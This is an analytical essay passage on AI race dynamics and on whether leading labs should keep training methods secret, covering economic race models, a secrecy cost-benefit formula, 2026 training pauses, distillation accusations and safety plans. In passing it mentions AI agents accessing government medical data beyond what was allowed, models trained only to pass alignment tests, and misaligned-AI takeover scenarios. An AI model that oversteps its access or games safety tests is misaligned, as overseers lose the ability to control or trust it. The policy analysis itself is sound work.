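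Their example of a harmful mistake comes from the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

OpenAI made a similar mistake in November 2022, when it rushed out ChatGPT because it feared launches by Google and Anthropic. Neither company was willing to launch yet, so OpenAI probably had a long lead, though it acted as if the lead were short. Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely because each company has to guess what its rivals are holding back.

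Extra effort tends to put a developer ahead more reliably as a technology becomes more predictable. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that it then gave speed even more priority over safety. AI developers can now forecast a model's loss before they train it, so they may also believe that extra effort will reliably put them ahead.

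A long lead does not always make a race safer. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarizing the same work, report that a wider gap makes the race riskier when enmity is high.

### Races that don't end

The race in Armstrong's model ends when one team wins. But real AI developers release a system and start on the next one, so the profits, users and tools from one round affect the following round.

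Economists disagree about whether a firm that is ahead will do more research than its challengers. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer would, because the product replaces profits the monopolist already has. If the old product earns 10 and the new one would earn 15, the monopolist gains 5 by inventing it, while a newcomer that took the whole market would gain 15. This fits Google's reluctance to release LaMDA when its search advertising was profitable.

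Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the monopolist should also count what it would lose to a newcomer. Suppose the monopolist earns 15 if it innovates first, but if the newcomer does, competition leaves the newcomer with 8 and the monopolist with 3. The monopolist then has 15 − 3 = 12 at stake and the newcomer only 8, so the monopolist has more reason to hurry. Google's behaviour after ChatGPT fits this argument better than the one they were answering.

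Races with many steps are closer to AI development. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in 1987 that in such races the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap narrows. If this holds for AI, we'd expect the leading companies to have hurried most in 2025 and 2026, when they were close together.

Being early also brings lasting advantages. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several: users' questions and corrections help improve the model, customers find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits, and a better internal model speeds up work on the next one. Amodei said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic could arguably have seized "the ChatGPT moment" with the first Claude, and that waiting "had real commercial consequences".

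*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper (Qi, 2026), models how this advantage brings releases forward. An AI system improves with time, but profits are worth less the later they come. In one example with invented numbers, quality approaches its maximum at a rate of 1 a year, and the company discounts future profits at 0.25 a year. A company without rivals would then wait 19 months to release. If a rival could launch at any time and the first to launch got 60 percent of the market, the first release would come at about 6 months.

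A secure lead would remove the pressure to launch at 6 months. But the company would still launch at 19 months, because that earns it the most money when harm to other people isn't counted. Qi treats pressure from rivals and the failure to count this harm as separate causes of early release, and the lead-preservation argument deals only with the first. The paper also assumes that a more developed model is always safer, which is doubtful for abilities such as hacking.

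### Who pays for a disaster, and who decides

A developer that causes a disaster pays for some of the harm through lawsuits and lost business, and other people bear the rest. It also receives only part of the benefit of a good model. Choi and colleagues show that a single company's interest in waiting matches society's when

harm it doesn't pay for / harm it pays for = customers' benefit beyond the price / its profit

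Suppose customers gain 30 for every 10 the company makes in profit, or three times as much. For a disaster that does 100 in damage, the company should then have to pay 25, so that others bear 75, which is also three times as much. If it would pay only 5, others would bear 95, or 19 times as much, and the company releases its AI too early. Bankruptcy limits what any company can pay, so liability works worst for the largest disasters.

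An organisation can also be less cautious than many of the people in it. Google's reviewers thought that Bard was not ready, but more senior people approved the launch. Partners can disagree too, as when OpenAI warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing and Microsoft went ahead. Staff who leave can take a lead with them, as Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer did when Google would not release their chatbot.

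The first company to release a dangerous model will often be the one that underestimated the danger most, even if every company is sincere. Suppose five developers independently assess a dangerous model, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent.

### Money, China and confidence

AI developers pay for much of their computing capacity before they know what it will earn. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on American infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, up to $185 billion. Developers can usually charge the most for a model in the months before rivals match it, so a company that delays a release can lose some of its most profitable sales while still paying for computing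 capacity.

Companies can quickly redirect resources when competition demands it. Qi recounts that Altman declared a "Code Red" in December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from planned products to respond. OpenAI had already lost its lead by then, so this isn't direct evidence of how a company behaves while ahead. But a leader that expects its rivals to respond the same way has less reason to slow down.

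Investors add to the pressure. By September 2026, as Karpf notes, Anthropic had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion ahead of its share sale. A company would find it harder to justify such figures if it planned to fall behind. Axios estimated that summer that about 40 percent of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, so the stakes extend well beyond the companies' own shareholders. But investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay.

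Executives also justify speed by pointing to China. Amodei wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project, which the United States began partly because it feared a German atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

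The argument about China often leaves out how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. If a third of Chinese progress came from these sources, and that third stopped during a six-month American pause, China would gain four months instead of six. This weakens the case for speed, though four months could still be most of a small lead.

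Leaders may also hurry because they trust their own safety work. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of building AI very small, and he rejects the idea that it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Not all of his employees share this confidence. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40 percent, though he stressed that this was a very rough guess.

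A company can even see its lead as a safety measure. Amodei denies that his "race to the top" means hurrying to finish safe AI before rivals finish something unsafe. But a company that believes it has more influence when it is first will see falling behind as harmful to safety as well as to profit.

### What a month is worth when AI helps with research

AI that speeds up AI research makes time in the lead more valuable. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on code they had not seen in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. A month's delay means forgoing a drop in loss of about 0.002 at the earlier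 rate and about 0.013 at the later rate.

Loss only partly measures ability. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Broader capability indexes don't show a matching break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use longer answers, but presented this as a hypothesis.

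AI may not have caused the break in OpenAI's figures either. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, OpenAI can't repeat most of the gain.

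There is more direct evidence of help from AI at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8). In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024 and still growing, nostalgebraist (2024) suggests another explanation, that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's may simply have done the same a year later.

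However, companies act on what they believe about their own research, and Amodei believes AI is the main cause. Suppose AI lets a leader work at 2 times normal speed and its rival at 1.8 times. In six months, the leader does 12 months of normal work and the rival does 10.8, so the gap grows by 1.2 months of work. If the leader stops for one month, it gives up two months of normal work, twice what it would lose without AI.

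The same acceleration makes caution more valuable, because safety researchers have less time to find problems before stronger models arrive. But the company keeps much of the benefit of faster research, while most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to other people. We should therefore expect the acceleration to push a profit-seeking leader toward speed, unless the leader thinks it would suffer from an accident too.

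### Reasons to wait

Customers give companies a reason to wait, as they probably did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and so do employees. When Anthropic announced its summer pause, it mentioned its employees' signatures on the *Pacing the Frontier* statement and said it would do more, according to Fortune (2026). Developers compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about the technology, so caution as well as speed can help them recruit.

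Politicians can also pressure developers to slow down. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in a letter Mowshowitz reproduces, quoting their earlier promises to stop if they could not control their models. He said senators would act if the companies did not. A law would apply to rivals too, so a leader could accept it without losing its lead.

Companies may also wait so that a competitor takes the risk first. In the model by Choi and colleagues, each company learns about the safety of its own AI model from what happens after its rival's release. If pre-release testing is unreliable and the two AI models are very similar, both companies may wait longer than would maximize their joint profit. Under other conditions, each company releases early only because it expects the other to, although both would wait if each trusted the other to. Choi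 and colleagues call this fear of missing out, and it fits OpenAI's hurry with ChatGPT well.

Safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted in an article by Mowshowitz, argues that AI developers are not in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. He says the danger is so great that it can be rational for a company to stop even alone, and that its decision would make it easier for others to follow. The economist Samuel Hammond, quoted in the same article, says the companies feel locked into such a dilemma, more with one another than with China.

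Armstrong's model partly supports Irving when the race is close. With an enmity of 0.6 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's expected payoff from staying in is only 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17. If it left for good, its rival could take every safety precaution, and the former leader would get 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival follows the same reasoning. The calculation no longer holds if other rivals remain, or if the developer still in the race is careless for reasons other than competition.

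### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training in summer 2026 when it had no clear lead, which the race model does not explain. The model by Choi and colleagues explains the pause better, though it covers releases rather than training. In that model, as the chance that a technology is unsafe rises, companies go from racing to waiting for one another, and finally none wants to go first, with or without competition. The Hugging Face break-in made dangerous behaviour seem more likely at every company, because their models are similar. Anthropic had seen milder incidents of its own, and it paused some training too.

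The first public pauses in training came in 2026, even though research time had become more valuable, which by itself should have made pauses rarer. Companies probably feared further accidents more than they feared losing that time, and employees and politicians probably also influenced them. The companies' explanations give little sign that liability mattered, although it may have influenced them privately.

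The incentives for speed are easier to see in what the companies kept doing. They kept selling their existing models and doing other research, and most of the pauses lasted weeks. Anthropic's November delay also left the company ways to catch up. Four days after the announcement, Kaplan warned that pretraining loss had drawbacks as a basis for a limit. In Lorica's summary of the problem, developers could instead get more out of reinforcement learning or use the time to find better ways to train the next model.

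Anthropic's 14-day waiting period more directly limits the advantage a new model gives its developer. The rule, which Häggström quotes, forbids using the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so safety researchers can apparently use it from the first day. Such a short wait fits Armstrong's model, in which a developer with a small lead can take only limited precautions without losing it.

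## What the record means for keeping training methods secret

According to the lead-preservation argument, secrecy lengthens a lead, which gives the leader time to spare, and the leader spends that time on caution, which lowers the risk from AI. If leaders spend only part of the time on caution, secrecy can still be worthwhile, but it has to add more time or harm the public less.

### A formula for the value of secrecy

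The net benefit of secrecy is roughly:

*L* × *s* × *r* − *K*

Secrecy adds *L* months to the lead, and the leader spends a share *s* of those months on caution. Each month of caution lowers the chance of a catastrophe by *r*. But secrecy also raises that chance by *K*, for instance by keeping outside researchers from finding a model's faults.

The numbers in this example are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Secrecy adds four months to the lead, each month of caution lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and secrecy itself raises that chance by 1 point.

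| Share spent on caution | Benefit (points) | Cost (points) | Net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | +1 |

Secrecy breaks even when the share of the added time that the leader spends on caution is *s* = *K* / (*L* × *r*) = 1 / (4 × 1) = 25 percent. If secrecy added only two months, the leader would have to spend half of that time on caution for secrecy to break even. If it added less than one month, secrecy would do net harm even if the leader spent all of the time on caution.

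The estimated shares for GPT-4, Mythos Preview and Anthropic's November delay run from 25 to about 50 percent, so secrecy would break even or better. But these estimates come only from cases in which a company waited. A leader that gives up half of its lead with every third model and nothing with the others would have an average share of 50 / 3, or about 17 percent, which is too low for secrecy to break even.

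The same estimates also mostly concern delayed products. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's training delay gained only two to three days, or about 3 percent of a three-month lead. At that share, the benefit in the example falls to 0.12 points. This figure is pessimistic because it leaves out the staff Anthropic moved to safety work and anything they achieve in the meantime.

Strictly, *s* should cover only the extra months that secrecy adds. If a company would spend six weeks on safety whether it was three or six months ahead, the longer lead adds no caution. Some caution seems not to depend on a lead, since OpenAI paused training in summer 2026 without a clear one. Anthropic's current policy, if it ever applied, would require more caution as the lead grew. In the earlier example, a seven-month lead obliged Anthropic to wait up to four months. If secrecy extended the lead to eight months,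 Anthropic would have to wait up to five, so the entire extra month could go to caution.

### How fast methods spread anyway

The lead over open-weight models puts a rough ceiling on *L*. The leading companies have kept most of their training methods secret since 2023, yet the best downloadable models in 2026 were only about three to seven months behind. Secrecy accounts for at most that gap, and better computers and data probably account for much of it. Leads over domestic rivals have also shrunk, from about 16 months for GPT-4 to a few months at most, though nobody can observe whether they would have shrunk faster without secrecy.

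Some knowledge spreads when people change jobs, as it did when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and LaMDA's creators left Google. Departing staff remember which experiments failed, even if their employer stops them from taking documents.

Rivals also work out methods on their own. The Brown students' copy of GPT-2 is only modest evidence, because OpenAI had published a paper about the model. Reasoning models are better evidence. OpenAI introduced its first in 2024 and kept the training method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, in early 2025. Competitors can learn from a successful product that an approach is worth trying, even if its maker publishes nothing else.

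How much of R1 came from DeepSeek's own research is disputed, because a company can train on a rival's outputs without knowing the rival's methods. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) says the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It says they got around regional restrictions by using "transfer stations", resellers that pass requests on and hide where they come from.

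The agencies also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had first released Fable 5 three months before the accusation, with classifiers meant to block such copying. If the agencies are right, even a company that guards its methods and watches for distillation can lose some of its advantage within weeks of a launch.

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. We can't tell from the number of tokens a company copied how much worse its models would have been without them. The agencies also list Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out months before either of them. Later updates to DeepSeek's models could explain this discrepancy.

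China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The ministry also defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, so it did not clearly deny the copying. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely, since developers who copy answers still need computers, engineers and a good base model.

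Hiding training methods does little to stop distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. A developer can restrict who uses the model or how much of its reasoning they see, but it has to show customers some of the model's output.

If Chinese developers really did rely mainly on distillation, an American pause would shrink the lead over China very little. The safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen call an early slowdown "basically free" when China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a forum post, summarizes their advice for a careful AI company.

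In the earlier example, a third of China's progress depended on American companies, and a six-month pause shortened their lead by four months. If 80 percent depended on them, the same pause would shorten it by only 1.2 months. If better security then cut that share to 20 percent, the pause would shorten the lead by 4.8 months. Better security would also increase the initial lead, so the leader might still have a longer lead after the pause. But with secrecy, each month of caution uses up more of the lead, which the lead-preservation argument leaves out. The leader would also lose ground to domestic rivals, who probably depend on it much less.

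### Secrecy from whom, and about what

Keeping dangerous methods from a hostile government or a criminal group can prevent harm however the leader uses its lead. The formula leaves out this benefit, which could justify secrecy even if *s* were zero. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation with China on AI safety, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The risk of hostile groups getting these methods is a good reason for strong security against theft, but a much weaker reason to withhold the same information from vetted inspectors, who could study a training method without publishing it.

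Others would keep capabilities research secret and publish safety research. Bostrom defended a version of this in 2017, and Amodei's "race to the top" relies on companies publishing safety techniques and detailed analyses of risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR wants outside investigators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, redacting only what they must to protect a company's intellectual property.

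She thinks both competitors and the public would benefit. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from papers and reports, which often lack the detail needed to repeat it. Outside scientists would also bring different incentives, since a catastrophe would harm them but they gain much less than employees from faster progress. Readers who can see the evidence can judge the investigators' work.

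Safety evidence is hard to separate from training methods. Cotra notes that when a model does well on alignment tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether its training merely taught it to do well on those tests. To find out, they would need to know how the company trained it, which the company wants to keep secret. METR's heavily redacted study of research speed at Anthropic had a similar problem.

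Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes how secrecy limited METR's investigation for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and each question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said theirs did not. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so it had little chance of finding a danger it had not already thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of them.

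Under total research transparency, everyone could see nearly everything an AI company's researchers can see, including training code and experimental results. Developers would still protect model weights and customer data. Competitors' researchers, who have the most relevant expertise and a reason to look for faults, could check whether a company was following its own rules. Cotra acknowledges that total transparency would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and a large part of the American lead over China. She expects the world to accept less transparency than this.

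A long secret lead also risks concentrating power. *Plan A*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, warns that even if a company makes its AI safe, a tiny group of people could control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. This risk grows with the length of the lead, so extra months have a drawback even when the leader is careful.

Of these positions, Cotra's proposal to publish the evidence and redact the rest fits the record most easily. It would reduce the harm from secrecy and probably shorten the lead only a little. If it cut *K* in the example from 1 point to 0.4 and left *L* at four months, the leader would need to spend only 10 percent of the added time on caution for secrecy to break even.

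### How much lead would be enough

In 2025, Greenblatt set out several plans for dealing with misaligned AI, sorted by how much time those in charge are willing to give up for safety. He and others have since developed the plans further, and AI Futures Project recommends the most ambitious one.

| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China, under an international deal | Many years; in the group's scenario, a 2029 deal delays superintelligence until 2040 |
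| B | The US government, which also tries to slow China | The American lead over China, plus any delay it causes there |
| C | A responsible company in the lead | Most of a lead of 1 to 12 months |
| D | A safety team whose company keeps going | Little or none |

Plan C comes closest to the lead-preservation argument. In it, the leading company is willing to make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Greenblatt and Larsen still call a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome", because the company has too little time to be confident that its systems are safe.

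Greenblatt and Larsen would have the company save most of its lead until AI can automate both AI research and safety research, because a pause is more productive then. If AI makes safety researchers twice as productive, a two-month pause gives them four months' worth of work, but if it makes them ten times as productive, they get 20 months' worth. These multipliers are invented. People still have to understand the results, and Greenblatt and Larsen expect this to limit the speedup. Waiting also means the company has to build a more dangerous model before it pauses. It would use most of its lead during the pause and keep some for afterwards, when AI systems would take over most of the work of developing and supervising their successors.

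The blogger Scott Alexander wants to preserve the option of Plan C. In his version, the careful companies go as fast as they can, make their AI safe once they are ahead, and release it at the last moment before careless rivals catch up. Like Aschenbrenner's version, this plan lets a company hurry today, so outsiders have to trust that it will be willing to stop later. In a reply to Alexander, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the plan on moral grounds.

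Alexander was arguing against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the idea that people who think their AI company is reckless should leave and warn the public. Buterin admires Alexander and accepts that he means well, but thinks his plan is in practice almost the same as openly trying to dominate the world's AI, because under both plans people who believe they are the good side should build dangerous technology first. Alexander had earlier argued for preferring methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, and Buterin uses this principle against him. Secrecy doesn't meet it, because it protects a careless leader's lead just as well as a careful one's.

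Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a company that stops improving its models and lets others overtake it. It could put all its resources into safety and offer the results to whoever is ahead, and governments would see that it was serious. They think competitors might not use the work, but warn that this is a convenient belief for a company. They doubt that any chief executive would agree to the plan. This kind of caution would not require a long lead or secrecy to protect one.

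The companies' behaviour in 2026 was between Plans C and D. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up training time for safety, which a company under Plan D would not do, but neither stopped all its research for several months. AI Futures Project predicted in *Plan A*, written before those pauses, that the winner of the race would not have much of a lead and would not slow down on its own to reduce existential risk. The pauses are some evidence against the second prediction, though they lasted weeks and neither company was about to win.

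The larger disagreement is over how much time safety requires. Even the two years Amodei hoped to gain are eight times a three-month lead, and Lifland thinks safety needs many years. Secrecy alone could not provide that much time, since doubling a three-month lead would leave a company only six months ahead.

A few months could still be valuable if the company used them to get more time. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest having AI help show governments the danger and design ways to verify an international agreement. A leading company that did this would have to publish some of what it knew, because a government is unlikely to restrain an industry based on evidence it can't examine.

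### Making a promise to wait believable

A company could make its promises easier to check by publishing the exact conditions under which it will pause. Anthropic's policy on using a lead doesn't specify a number of months or an agreed way to measure them. A stronger promise would include both, for example by requiring a pause whenever an outside index put the company more than three months ahead. The company could still rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did with its fixed rule in February, so advance notice of any change would also help.

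Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes a simpler rule, under which a company may use only publicly released models for its own AI research. A company that held back a release would then also slow its research. Using METR's figures, Brinton calculated that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a model of the same class. Under Brinton's rule, they could not have used it for AI research during that time.

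Brinton doesn't think the rule would slow AI enough by itself. It might also give a company eager to use a new model for research a reason to release it sooner, perhaps before its safeguards were ready. A waiting period avoids this problem, because releasing the model doesn't end the wait.

Outside investigators could make a promise more believable by checking the company's internal records. But Cotra thinks companies' current claims about safety are mostly too vague to confirm or disprove, so investigators first need to produce much better evidence. Checking a trigger tied to the length of a lead also requires information about several companies. METR has already collected confidential answers from four developers at once. A group with similar access to their unreleased models could tell a leader that it had time to spare without revealing anyone's methods. It would also have to tell some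 companies that the race was close, which, judging by Armstrong's model, could make them less careful.

A law would be harder for a company to abandon than a promise. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would require a risk assessment each time a company began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block training and internal use, as well as commercial release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor. He would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, which is probably easier to measure than whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

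Jackson gives a recent example of why disclosure should not be left to the companies. When OpenAI's agents accessed medical data held by the Australian government, the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. He wants governments to decide whether models are safe enough to release.

A law would also make caution depend less on having a lead. If every American developer had to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, the leader could wait without falling behind its domestic rivals, even if they knew its methods. The leader would then need to keep its methods secret for safety purposes mainly from thieves and developers outside the law's reach.
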